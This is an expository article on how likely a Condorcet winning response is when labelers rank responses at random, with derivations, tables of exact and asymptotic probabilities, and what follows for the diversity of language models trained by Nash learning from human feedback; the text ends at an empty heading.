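# How likely is a Condorcet winning response under random rankings, and what follows for the diversity of language model outputs

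## What is a Condorcet winning response, and what does the random ranking model assume?

A Condorcet winning response is an answer to a prompt that would beat every other answer in a one-on-one majority vote. The concept comes from voting theory and is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who studied such contests in the late eighteenth century. It appears in research on language models because developers train these models on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they picked. Because people disagree, any training method has to combine their conflicting preferences into a single model, which is a voting problem.

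Condorcet found that a group of voters may have no winner even when each voter's preferences are consistent. The absence of a winner could be good for the diversity of language model outputs. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if people's rankings are random, a winning response almost never exists once there are many responses to choose from. They also proved that when there is no winning response, one way of training on comparisons produces a model that varies its answers. How much this implies for the diversity of real models depends on what "random" and "varies" mean in these results.

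### Rankings and majorities

Suppose a single prompt, such as a request for advice on whether to accept a job abroad, has n possible responses. Each of m labelers, the people whose judgments count as votes, ranks all n responses from best to worst, with no ties. Because each labeler gives a ranking, one who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

P(A ≻ B) is the share of labelers who rank A above B. If that share is more than one half, A beats B. The majority relation records which response beats which across all pairs, but not by how much, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split look the same.

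Two responses can tie only when the number of labelers, m, is even. Liu and colleagues assume that no ties occur, because an exact split is very unlikely in a large population. This assumption is less reasonable for a small pool. If four labelers rank at random, for example, any given pair ties with probability 3/8. The examples below use odd numbers of labelers unless they concern ties.

A response W is a Condorcet winning response (a winning response, for short) if P(W ≻ X) > 1/2 for every other response X. There can be at most one winning response. If W and V both qualified, more than half of the labelers would rank W above V and more than half would rank V above W. Some labeler would then have to rank each above the other, which is impossible.

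### Cycles, with and without a winner

The standard example of a group with no winner has three labelers and three responses. The labelers rank them ABC, BCA and CAB, best first. The first and third labelers put A above B, the first and second put B above C, and the second and third put C above A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. For each response, two of the three labelers prefer the same alternative. A loop in which each response beats the next and the last beats the first is called a Condorcet cycle.

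If there are no ties, a missing winner always implies a cycle. Some other response beats each response, so we can start from any response, move to one that beats it, and repeat. Because the list of responses is finite, we must eventually return to one we have already visited. The responses from the first visit to the second, taken in reverse order, form a cycle. With ties, there may be neither a winner nor a cycle, as when one labeler ranks AB and another ranks BA.

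Every cycle in the majority relation contains three responses that form a cycle themselves. Take the shortest cycle among its responses and suppose it has more than three members: A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to Z, which beats A. If Z beat B, dropping A would leave a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. So B beats Z, and A, B and Z form a cycle of three.

The converse is false, because the responses that lose to a winner can form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each table entry is the share of labelers who prefer the row's response to the column's.

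| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| B | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| C | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| D | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which forms a cycle. But D beats all three, so D is the winning response.

Three labelers are enough to build a similar case. Suppose they rank four responses ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D wins each of its contests by two votes to one, so it is the winning response, and A, B and C form the same cycle as before. A winning response needs a majority in every contest, but a different majority can prefer it each time, so it can win even if, like D, it is no labeler's first choice.

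With three responses and no ties, there is a cycle exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With four or more, the lack of a winner still implies a cycle, but a cycle can occur even when there is a winner.

### The random ranking model

Calculating how often a winner exists requires a probability model for the rankings. The simplest is the random ranking model, which voting theorists call impartial culture. Each of the m labelers independently draws one of the n! possible rankings with equal probability, 1/n!. Any given profile, the list of every labeler's ranking, therefore has probability 1/(n!)^m.

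The random ranking model assumes that every labeler ranks every response, although in practice labelers usually rank only a few. It also assumes that labelers share no culture, training or taste that would make their rankings similar. No response is better than any other, and each labeler is as likely to rank A above B as B above A. Any majority is therefore due entirely to chance in which rankings the m labelers drew, not to an underlying public opinion.

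Liu and colleagues defend the assumption only for subjective questions. They argue that age, gender and cultural background can spread people's preferences on these questions so widely that they approach a uniform distribution over rankings. Voting theorists mostly treat the model as an unrealistic benchmark that is useful because it makes cycles unusually likely.

The smallest interesting case, three labelers and three responses, can be counted by hand. There are six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. Consider the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of these three results needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. No ranking can agree with all three results, so each labeler supplies at most two votes. The cycle therefore occurs only if each labeler supplies exactly two votes and each result receives exactly two. The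 rankings that supply two are ABC, BCA and CAB, and each opposes a different result, so each labeler must hold a different one. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign them. The opposite cycle accounts for another 6 profiles.

So 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, a probability of 1/18, and a winner exists with probability 17/18, or about 94.4 percent.

Counting the winners directly gives the same answer. Response A wins if at most one labeler puts B above it and at most one puts C above it. This happens in 8 profiles where all three labelers rank A first, 48 where exactly two do, and 12 where one ranks A first, another puts only B above it, and the third puts only C above it. The total is 68, and it is the same for B and C, so a winner exists in 3 × 68 = 204 = 216 − 12 profiles. The same method works for larger cases. Two responses can never both win, and the model treats all responses alike, so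 the probability that a winner exists is n times the probability that any given response wins.

The three majority votes are correlated because they come from the same rankings. A labeler who puts A above B also puts A above C with probability 2/3, not 1/2. If the votes were independent fair coin tosses, two of the eight outcomes would be cyclic, and the probability of a cycle would be 1/4 instead of 1/18.

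The correlation between the vote count for A over B and the vote count for A over C is 1/3 for any number of labelers, so this dependence does not fade as the number grows. Liu and colleagues repeat a mistaken argument, which they credit to a 1973 paper by J.-M. Blin, that it fades as the number of labelers goes to infinity. That argument leads to the formula 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2) for the probability of a cycle, which gives 1/4 at n = 3. Their own theorems, for a fixed number of labelers, use a different argument.

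The random ranking model assumes that every ranking is equally likely for each labeler, which is different from assuming that every division of opinion is equally likely. A division records how many labelers hold each ranking but not who holds it. Three labelers can divide over six rankings in 56 ways, 2 of which are cyclic. The model that treats these divisions as equally likely, which voting theorists call impartial anonymous culture, therefore gives a 1/28 probability of a cycle. Liu and colleagues open their discussion of three responses with a simulation in which about 6 percent of cases are cyclic. That simulation draws the shares of the six rankings uniformly, as in impartial anonymous culture, so its result is not an estimate for random rankings.

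### From rankings to a trained model

A language model's policy for a given prompt is the probability distribution from which it draws its response. A policy that gives positive probability to more than one response is a mixed strategy, a term from game theory.

Training a policy on human judgments usually involves a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score. Developers fit the scores to people's comparisons of responses, normally by assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit the reward model and then train the policy to produce responses that score highly. They usually add a KL penalty, which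 grows as the policy's distribution of answers moves away from its starting distribution.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use scores. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-player zero-sum game between policies. Both policies draw a response to the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the share of labelers who prefer its response to the other's. The goal is to find the policy π with the highest worst-case payoff against any opponent π′, which is the solution of max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

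Cycles and missing winners matter to these methods in different ways. Scores are numbers, and numbers cannot run in a circle, so a cycle is trouble for any reward model. Liu and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the majority relation exactly when it contains no cycle. For NLHF the thing to look at is the winner, and the claim about diversity has two steps:

1. Under the random ranking model with a fixed number of labelers, three or more, the probability that a winning response exists falls toward zero as the number of responses grows.
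2. NLHF training, carried all the way to the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, puts all its probability on one response only when a winning response exists. Without a winner, the policy is mixed.

Together, the steps imply that with enough responses NLHF will almost always yield a model that gives more than one answer. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim of "preserving minority preferences without explicit regularization". A policy can mix several responses without including any that a minority of labelers especially wanted, and neither step shows which responses end up in the mixture.

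Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long, Zhekun Shi, Weijie Su and Jiancong Xiao first made the claim for language models in March 2025, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They revised the paper in April 2026, and the Annals of Statistics published it in its August 2026 issue. The International Conference on Machine Learning also lists it among its papers. The early version used uniformly random rankings. The published version proves its probability results under the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and responses with higher weights tend to rank higher. The random ranking model is the special case where all weights are equal.

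## Why does a winning response become rarer as responses are added?

A language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers to one prompt, but only a limited number of people will judge them. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of labelers, m, and let the number of responses, n, grow. Voting theorists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which a large electorate chooses among a few candidates. When m is fixed and rankings are uniformly random, a winning response becomes rarer as n grows because it has to beat all n − 1 rivals, and each added response is another rival that a majority might prefer.

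That reasoning shows that a winner becomes rarer as responses are added, but not how quickly. If the contests were independent fair coin tosses, a winner would exist with probability n/2^(n−1) for n responses, or 3.5 percent for nine. *Condorcet's Paradox* (Gehrlein, 1983) lists the exact probability as 70.1 percent for three labelers who rank nine responses at random. The exact probability is much higher because a response's wins tend to be correlated, since a response near the top of most rankings is hard for any rival to beat.

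### What one more response changes

A new response can disqualify the existing winner by beating it, but it can also become the winner itself, so adding a response doesn't automatically make a winner less likely. With three labelers and three responses, a winner exists with probability 17/18. A fourth response beats an existing winner with probability 5/18. It beats all three old responses and becomes the winner with probability 4/18, sometimes replacing an old winner. The probability of a winner therefore falls by 1/18 to 16/18, or about 88.9 percent. With a single labeler, the probability wouldn't change, because a new response that beats the top response always becomes the winner.

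The probability that there is no winner therefore doubles between three and four responses, from 1/18 to 2/18. May (1971), in *Some mathematical remarks on the paradox of voting*, noted that the same doubling occurs whatever the number of labelers. For an odd panel the proof is short. Let r be the probability that response A beats two particular rivals, and q the probability that it beats three. Reversing every ranking leaves the random ranking model unchanged, so r and q are also the probabilities that A loses to two and to three particular rivals. The probability that A loses to none of three rivals is then

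1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3r − q.

But a response that loses to none of the other three beats all of them, so this probability also equals q, which gives 2q = 3r − 1/2. A winner exists with probability 3r among three responses and 4q among four, and 4q = 2(3r) − 1. The probability of no winner among four is therefore 1 − 4q = 2(1 − 3r), twice the probability among three.

For three labelers, Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin (1979), in *Condorcet Proportions and Kelly's Conjectures*, proved that every added response strictly lowers the probability of a winner. Their proof starts from an exact count. With three labelers, A wins exactly when no rival stands above it in two of the three rankings, so the sets of responses that the labelers place above A must not overlap. If those sets have a₁, a₂ and a₃ members, the number of profiles that fit is

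(n−1)! (n−1−a₁)! (n−1−a₂)! (n−1−a₃)! / (n−1−a₁−a₂−a₃)!

Adding this up over all sizes with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ n − 1 gives the number of profiles in which A wins. At n = 3 the total is 68, which matches the hand count. Fishburn and his co-authors showed that going from n to n + 1 responses always increases the number of winning profiles by a smaller factor than the number of possible profiles.

J. S. Kelly conjectured in 1974 that the probability also declines at every step for panels of five or more labelers. Fishburn and colleagues could prove only parts of this. For example, they showed that any odd panel of three or more labelers is less likely to have a winner among four or five responses than among three. Exact counting quickly becomes unwieldy, and Gehrlein's formula for just five labelers is a sixfold sum with another sum inside it.

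### Deriving the rate

Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, avoided the counting by generating the rankings from random scores. Each labeler gives each response a score drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and then ranks the responses from the lowest score (best) to the highest (worst). Every ordering of n independent uniform scores is equally likely, so this produces exactly the random ranking model.

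Suppose the m labelers give response A the scores x₁, …, xₘ. Labeler j then prefers a given rival to A with probability xⱼ, because that is the probability that the rival's score falls below xⱼ. Once A's scores are known, its contests with different rivals are independent, because each rival's scores are drawn independently.

Let l be m/2, rounded up. A fails to win if at least l labelers prefer the same rival to A. Let Q(x) be the probability that at least l labelers prefer a given rival to A. Given its scores, A then wins with probability (1 − Q(x))^(n−1).

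Suppose three labelers each give response A a score of 0.1, which puts it in the top tenth of the scale for all of them. A rival beats A if at least two labelers prefer it, which happens with probability 0.028. The probability that A wins every contest is 0.77 against nine rivals, 0.06 against 99, and less than one in a trillion against 999. A response therefore needs much better scores to be likely to win among a thousand responses than among ten.

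To find out how much better, we need a simpler expression for Q. For any particular group of l labelers, the probability that all of them prefer the rival is the product of their x's. Adding these products over all possible groups of l labelers gives the l-th elementary symmetric polynomial, written e_l(x). For three labelers,

e₂(x) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

This sum is slightly larger than Q because it counts a rival more than once if more than l labelers prefer it. For three labelers, the exact expression is Q = e₂(x) − 2x₁x₂x₃. The last term is negligible when the x's are small, and only small x's matter when n is large.

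For small Q, (1 − Q)^(n−1) is close to exp(−nQ). The probability that A wins is therefore about exp(−n e_l(x)), averaged over all the scores A might have received:

P(A wins) ≈ ∫ exp(−n e_l(x)) dx₁ … dxₘ.

The dependence on n comes out with a change of scale. Put x = n^(−1/l) z in every coordinate. Each term of e_l is a product of l of the x's, so n e_l(x) becomes e_l(z), with no n left in it. The m integration variables each contribute a factor n^(−1/l), or n^(−m/l) altogether. As n grows, the upper limit of integration for each z goes to infinity. This gives

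P(A wins) ≈ C n^(−m/l), where C = ∫₀^∞ … ∫₀^∞ exp(−e_l(z)) dz₁ … dzₘ.

Multiplying by n, as in the three-response count, gives the probability that a winner exists:

P(a winner exists) ≈ C n^(1−m/l).

The exponent reflects how high a typical winner must rank, which is in about the top n^(−1/l) share of every labeler's ranking. With three labelers and 10,000 responses, l is 2 and the share is 1 percent, so the winner must be in roughly every labeler's top hundred. A given response is in the top 1 percent of all three rankings with probability one in a million, so among 10,000 responses we expect only 0.01 such responses. As n grows, the required share shrinks, and the extra responses do not make up for the lower chance that each one falls within that share in all m rankings. The constant C corrects for less even cases, such as a response that two labelers rank first and the third ranks low.

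Sauermann proved the result by bounding the error from each approximation. Scores for which Q exceeds 2 ln n/(n−1) contribute at most n^(−2) to A's probability of winning. For the remaining scores, e_l(x) approximates Q with a relative error of order (ln n/n)^(1/l). The constant C must also be finite, which is not obvious. For example, the integral of exp(−xy) over all positive x and y is infinite, because x can be very large while y is close to zero. She proved that C is at most (m!)², and therefore finite, whenever l is less than m.

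Her theorem covers odd panels, which she writes as m = 2k − 1, so that l = k. For fixed k, the probability that a winner exists is

C_k n^(−(k−1)/k) + O((ln n)^(1/k)/n),

where C_k is the integral above. The second term means that the error is at most some constant, which may depend on k, times (ln n)^(1/k)/n.

### Three labelers in numbers

For three labelers the constant has an exact value:

C = ∫∫∫ exp(−(xy + xz + yz)) dx dy dz, with each variable running from 0 to infinity.

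Integrate over z first. The part of the exponent that contains z is −z(x + y), so this step gives 1/(x + y):

C = ∫∫ exp(−xy)/(x + y) dx dy.

Next substitute y = tx, so that dy = x dt. The x from dy cancels the x in the denominator x(1 + t), leaving

C = ∫ 1/(1 + t) [ ∫ exp(−tx²) dx ] dt.

The inner integral is half of a Gaussian integral and equals (1/2)√(π/t). This leaves (√π/2) times the integral of 1/((1 + t)√t), which equals π by the substitution t = u². So C = π^(3/2)/2, or about 2.784, and the probability of a winner is about 2.784/√n.

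At small n this approximation is poor. For three responses it gives 1.61, which is not even a possible probability. A better one comes from going back to the integral before any approximation. With three labelers, one of the three integrations has an exact answer, and the probability of a winner is exactly

∫₀¹∫₀¹ [(1 − xy)ⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ(1 − y)ⁿ] / (x + y − 2xy) dx dy.

For large n this expands to 2.784/√n − 2/n plus smaller terms. Stopping the integration at 1 instead of infinity subtracts 2/n, the second term in the numerator subtracts another 1/n, and the −2xy in the denominator adds 1/n back. The −2/n term comes from expanding the integral, not from Sauermann's theorem, which only bounds the size of the error. It can be checked against Gehrlein's table of exact values for up to 25 responses.

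| Responses | Exact | 2.784/√n | 2.784/√n − 2/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 1.607 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 1.245 | 0.845 |
| 9 | 0.701 | 0.928 | 0.706 |
| 15 | 0.582 | 0.719 | 0.586 |
| 25 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.477 |
| 100 | | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| 1,000 | | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | | 0.028 | 0.028 |

When three people rank responses at random, the probability of a Condorcet winning response approaches zero as responses are added, but the decline is slow. The exact probability is 0.510 with 21 responses, drops below one half by 23, and is still nearly one half with 25. After that, halving the probability takes about four times as many responses, and reducing it to 1 percent takes roughly 77,000.

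### From a conjecture to an exact rate

In 1968 Garman and Kamien calculated the probability of a Condorcet winner for small numbers of voters and alternatives. From the results, they conjectured that for a fixed panel this probability tends to zero as alternatives are added. May proved this in 1971 for every panel of three or more and remarked that small panels approach the limit very slowly. He also found the rate of decline for three labelers, including the constant π^(3/2)/2.

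For five or more labelers, according to Liu and colleagues, May proved only an upper bound, a multiple of 1/√n, and the true rate remained unknown for about fifty years. Sauermann found the rate for all odd panels and improved the error term for three labelers. Her paper mistakenly calls May's constant C₃. In her notation three labelers correspond to k = 2, so the constant is C₂.

The exponent is 1/2 for three labelers, 2/3 for five and 3/4 for seven. It approaches 1 as the panel grows but never reaches it for an odd panel. Once n is large, multiplying the number of responses by ten divides the probability by about 3.2 with three labelers, 4.6 with five and 5.6 with seven. These exponents describe a fixed panel as n goes to infinity, not a panel that itself becomes very large.

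The limiting rates also overstate the decline for a realistic list of responses. Between 9 and 25 responses, Gehrlein's exact values for three labelers fall from 0.701 to 0.475, about as fast as n^(−0.38). For five labelers they fall from 0.632 to 0.379, about as fast as n^(−0.50), whereas the limiting rate is n^(−2/3). Larger panels approach their limiting rate more slowly because the relative error in Sauermann's formula for 2k − 1 labelers shrinks only like (ln n/n)^(1/k), which is a fourth root for seven labelers.

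The same integral shows that, when n is large, an added response ends an existing win about m/l times as often as it becomes the winner. This ratio is 3/2 for three labelers, 5/3 for five and 7/4 for seven. It follows from the probability that a given response wins, which is close to C n^(−m/l). One more rival lowers this probability by a fraction m/(l·n), and there are n existing responses that can lose a win. The added response wins with probability about C n^(−m/l), so the losses are about m/l times the gains. Since m/l is greater than 1 for any fixed panel of two or more labelers, each added response lowers the probability of a winner once n is large enough. This agrees with Kelly's conjecture for large n but leaves open what happens at smaller n.

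### Even panels and ties

When the number of labelers is even, a single tie disqualifies a response. With four labelers, for example, a response cannot win if two of them prefer the same rival to it.

In the derivation this means that l = m/2 for every even panel, so m/l = 2 and the exponent is 1. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding rate up to logarithmic factors for both even and odd panels. Sauermann stated her theorem only for odd panels, but her proof that the integral is finite also works for even ones, so the derivation gives the constant too. For two labelers, C = 1 and the probability is exactly 1/n, because a response beats every rival only if both labelers rank it first. For four labelers, the integral is about 1.17, so the probability is about 1.17/n.

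Adding a labeler to an odd panel can therefore make a winner much rarer. Among 100 random responses, the probability of a winner is 0.26 with three labelers and little more than 0.01 with four. Gehrlein reports a 1979 theorem by Buckley and Westen that, when there are at least three responses, adding one labeler to an odd panel always lowers the probability of a strict winner, and adding one to an even panel always raises it.

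Most of this extra decline comes from ties, and counting *unbeaten* responses removes their effect. A response is unbeaten if no rival has a majority against it, even if some rivals tie with it. An unbeaten response is the same as a winner when the panel is odd, but an even panel can have several unbeaten responses if they all tie with one another. Fishburn and colleagues used this weaker definition of a Condorcet alternative, so their figures for even panels are not probabilities of a strict winner.

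The rate for unbeaten responses follows from the same method, though this is a derivation and not a published theorem. In an even panel, a rival now needs m/2 + 1 supporters to rule a response out. Replace l with m/2 + 1 everywhere. A given response is then unbeaten with probability of order n^(−2m/(m+2)), because m divided by m/2 + 1 is 2m/(m + 2). Multiplying by n gives the expected number of unbeaten responses:

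n^(1 − 2m/(m+2)) = n^(−(m−2)/(m+2)), up to a constant factor, for even m of at least 4.

This is an expected number rather than a probability because more than one response can be unbeaten. The probability that at least one response is unbeaten is at most the expected number, so it also goes to zero for even-sized panels of four or more.

| Labelers | Exponent for a strict winner | Exponent for the expected number unbeaten |
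|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 1 | 3/5 |

Two labelers are an exception. A rival beats a response only if both labelers prefer it, so each labeler's first choice is unbeaten. The expected number of unbeaten responses grows with n. If the responses are listed in the first labeler's order, the i-th is unbeaten exactly when the second labeler ranks it above all i − 1 responses before it, which has probability 1/i. The expected number is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 responses. Here l equals m, the only case in which the integral for C is infinite.

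With four labelers and three responses, at least one response is always unbeaten. If all three were beaten, they would form a cycle, and each of the three majorities would need at least three votes, for a total of at least nine. But each ranking can agree with at most two of the three results, so four labelers can supply at most eight. With four responses, every response can be beaten. If the labelers rank them ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each response loses to another by three votes to one.

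Even so, unbeaten responses remain common as many responses are added. For four labelers, the exact integral gives an expected 1.375 unbeaten responses out of two and 1.57 out of three. With a thousand responses, the expected number is still about 1, while the probability of a strict winner is only about 0.001. Liu and colleagues assume there are no ties when they connect winners to the training game, but their probability result for panels with an even number of labelers counts every tie as a failure to win. For a small even panel, a very low probability of a strict winner may therefore mostly reflect ties. A policy that always gives one unbeaten response still gets at least half the vote against any alternative, so it can be an equilibrium of the training game without mixing.

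## How does the probability depend on the number of labelers?

With three responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists under random rankings is 0.944 for three labelers, 0.931 for five and 0.925 for seven. It keeps falling for larger odd numbers of labelers and approaches about 0.912. For any fixed number of responses n of at least three, the probability also approaches a constant between 0 and 1 as the number of labelers m grows. That constant decreases with n faster than the probability for three labelers does.

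### Why the probability levels off

Response A's margin over a rival, B, is the number of labelers who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Each of the m labelers adds +1 or −1 to the margin with equal probability, so the margin has mean 0 and standard deviation √m. A is the Condorcet winner if its margins over all n − 1 rivals are positive. Dividing the margins by √m doesn't change their signs, and by the central limit theorem, the rescaled margins approach jointly normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, as m grows.

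Any two of A's margins have a correlation of 1/3 in a panel of any size, because each labeler moves both in the same direction with probability 2/3 and in opposite directions with probability 1/3. These normal variables have the same correlation. Without it, the limit for ten responses would be 2 percent instead of 51 percent.

With three responses, A has two rivals, and we need the probability that two normal variables with correlation 1/3 are both positive. Picture a random arrow in the plane that is equally likely to point in any direction, and two fixed directions separated by an angle whose cosine is 1/3, about 70.5 degrees. If the arrow's two coordinates are independent standard normals, its components along the fixed directions are normal variables with exactly the right correlation. Both are positive when the arrow points within 90 degrees of both directions, which leaves an arc of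 180 − 70.5 = 109.5 degrees out of 360. In symbols, this share is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 0.304. Any of the three responses can be the winner, so the limit is

3 × (1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)) ≈ 0.912.

Guilbaud published this number in 1952 without explaining how he got it. Others later connected it to the normal distribution. In 2005, *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, gave a rigorous derivation for any number of responses and for both odd and even numbers of labelers.

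### The limit for any number of responses

For more than three responses, it helps to use the random scores from which Sauermann built the rankings. The number of labelers who prefer A to B has variance m/4, of which m/12 comes from A's scores and m/6 from B's. A's scores are the same in all of its contests, so those contests share a third of their variance, which again gives the correlation of 1/3.

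In the limit, A's rescaled margin over B can be written as √(1/3) Y + √(2/3) W, where Y measures how well A did with the whole panel and W depends on the rival. Both are standard normal, and each rival has its own independent W. A beats a rival when W is greater than −Y/√2. Call this threshold u. It is normal with variance 1/2, so its density is e^(−u²)/√π, and once u is known the contests are independent. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, A beats all its rivals with probability (1 − Φ(u))^(n−1). Averaging over u and multiplying by n gives

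P(a winner exists) → (n/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))^(n−1) du,

with u running over the whole real line. May had this formula in 1971.

The exact formula for a finite panel is hard to use when there are many labelers. In *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Maassen and Bezembinder gave an exact integral for any number of labelers, with one dimension per labeler. They evaluated it for three to six labelers and warned that the integrand becomes "forbiddingly complicated" for large panels.

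The table gives the probability for odd-sized panels and for the limit as the number of labelers grows. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects these values from earlier calculations.

| Responses | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 15 labelers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.825 |
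| 5 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.705 | 0.685 |
| 7 | 0.761 | 0.704 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

As the number of labelers grows, the probability of a Condorcet winning response approaches 0.511 with ten responses and a value below one half with eleven. With three labelers, it takes about twice as many responses for the probability to fall below one half.

Harrison-Trainor also proved that every possible majority relation keeps a positive probability as the number of labelers grows. Some of these relations have a winner and others don't, so the limiting probability of a winner is neither 0 nor 1.

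### Odd and even panels

For odd panels, the probability of a winner approaches its limit from above as the panel grows. Kelly conjectured that adding two labelers to an odd panel always lowers this probability, and Fishburn and colleagues proved it for three and four responses. For even panels, the probability of a strict winner approaches the limit from below, because ties prevent some responses from winning. Fishburn and colleagues also showed that, for three responses, adding two labelers to an even panel always raises this probability.

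Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, worked out how quickly the probability converges. For a fixed number of responses, they proved that the probability that a given response wins is

a₀ + a₁/√m + an error of order 1/m,

where a₀ is the limit. The coefficient a₁ is zero for odd panels and negative for even ones. This explains why the 15-labeler column is already so close to the limit. An even panel needs to be far larger. For three responses, their formula for a₁ works out to −1/√(2π), so the probability that any winner exists is about 0.912 − 1.197/√m. With 99 labelers the probability is 0.913, but with 100 it is only about 0.8.

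Ties account for the gap. A given pair of responses ties with probability close to √(2/(πm)), which is still 8 percent for 100 labelers. The large difference between three and four labelers in the previous section therefore disappears only slowly as panels grow.

### When there are many labelers and many responses

To see how the limit behaves for large n, integrate the formula by parts, as Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari did. After a change of sign in u, this gives

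2√π ∫ u φ(u) Φ(u)ⁿ du,

where φ is the standard normal density. Now (n + 1) φ(u) Φ(u)ⁿ is the density of the largest of n + 1 independent standard normal variables. If E is the expected value of that largest variable, the limiting probability is exactly

2√π × E/(n + 1).

For three responses, the expected largest of four standard normals is 1.029, and 3.545 × 1.029/4 = 0.912, as before. The expected maximum of n normals grows very slowly, like √(2 ln n). Substituting this gives the leading behavior for large n:

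P(a winner exists) ≈ √(8π ln n)/n.

The approximation is still 22 percent too high at 100 responses and 11 percent too high at 10,000, so the exact expression is better for calculation. The next table compares its values with those for three labelers.

| Responses | 3 labelers | Limit for large panels | √(8π ln n)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.475 | 0.270 | 0.360 |
| 100 | 0.258 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
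| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.0115 | 0.0132 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |

A very large panel reaches a 1 percent chance of a winner at roughly 1,200 responses, where three labelers need about 77,000.

Here is a rough derivation of the 1/n. To win all n − 1 contests, A needs a chance of about 1/n or less of losing each one, so the threshold u must be far below zero. Since u has half the variance of the rivals' W, a value that W falls below with probability 1/n is one that u falls below with probability about 1/n², ignoring logarithms. Each of the n responses has this chance of winning, so the probability that one of them does is about n × 1/n² = 1/n. For a panel of three, each response's chance is n^(−3/2) instead of n^(−2), so winners are less rare.

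*Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications* (Isaksson and Mossel, 2009) compares majority voting with all other rules that decide each pair only from the labelers' preferences between those two responses and treat all responses alike. It proves that, for any fixed number of responses, no such rule gives a noticeably higher probability of a winner than majority voting does in a large electorate, provided every labeler's influence is small enough. A labeler's influence is the probability that changing that person's vote would change the result. The condition is needed because there is always a winner if one labeler decides every contest. An earlier paper, *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions*, had already bounded the probability for all such low-influence rules by n^(−1+o(1)), meaning 1/n up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

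### Letting both numbers grow

All of these limits first send m to infinity with n fixed and then let n grow, so they don't show what happens when m and n grow together. The usual proof counts how many labelers hold each of the n! rankings and approximates those counts with a normal distribution, which is hard when n! is also growing rapidly.

Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, used Sauermann's random scores instead of the counts. Given A's scores, the votes in each contest are independent, and he bounded the error from treating their sum as normal. He proved that if m grows faster than n⁴, the probability of a winner equals the large-electorate integral plus an error of order n²/√m. He also bounded the integral by a multiple of √(ln n) × ln ln n/n, so when m grows this fast, the probability of a winner goes to zero.

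The integral in Pittel's theorem has the weight e^(−u²/2) with no constant in front, while the one in his proof has e^(−u²)/√π, as above. The proof's version is correct, because under the theorem's version the probability of a winner among two responses would be 2.5.

Pittel's bound on the integral improves on two earlier ones. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved a bound of order 1/√n, which Pittel quotes with an extra factor of ln n. Élie de Panafieu privately gave Pittel a bound of order (ln n)^(3/2)/n. The formula with the expected maximum shows that the true order is √(ln n)/n, so Pittel's bound is too large only by a factor of ln ln n.

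The theorem requires a very large m. With 100 responses, n⁴ is 100 million. Even when m meets this requirement, the theorem guarantees only that the probability goes to zero, because the error term can be larger than the integral. The integral dominates only if m grows faster than about n⁶/ln n.

Sauermann's rate covers the other extreme, a fixed panel. She gives the constant for each panel size as an explicit integral, but her error bound depends on the number of labelers in an unspecified way, so her theorem can't be applied directly to a growing panel. This leaves a wide gap for panels that grow without limit but no faster than n⁴. Pittel asks whether his condition can be relaxed, and Caizergues and colleagues set the double limit aside.

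Winners are unlikely to become common in that range, because the fixed-panel exponent approaches 1 as the panel grows, which fits the large-electorate rate of 1/n up to a logarithmic factor. Kelly's conjecture about adding two labelers, if it holds for every number of responses, would imply that the probability goes to zero. No larger odd panel could then have a higher probability of a winner than a panel of three, and the probability for three labelers goes to zero as n grows. The same would be true of even panels, since adding one labeler to an odd panel lowers the probability of a strict winner. However, the conjecture would not give the rate, and the proof for three and four responses doesn't help when n is large.

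### Why more votes don't help

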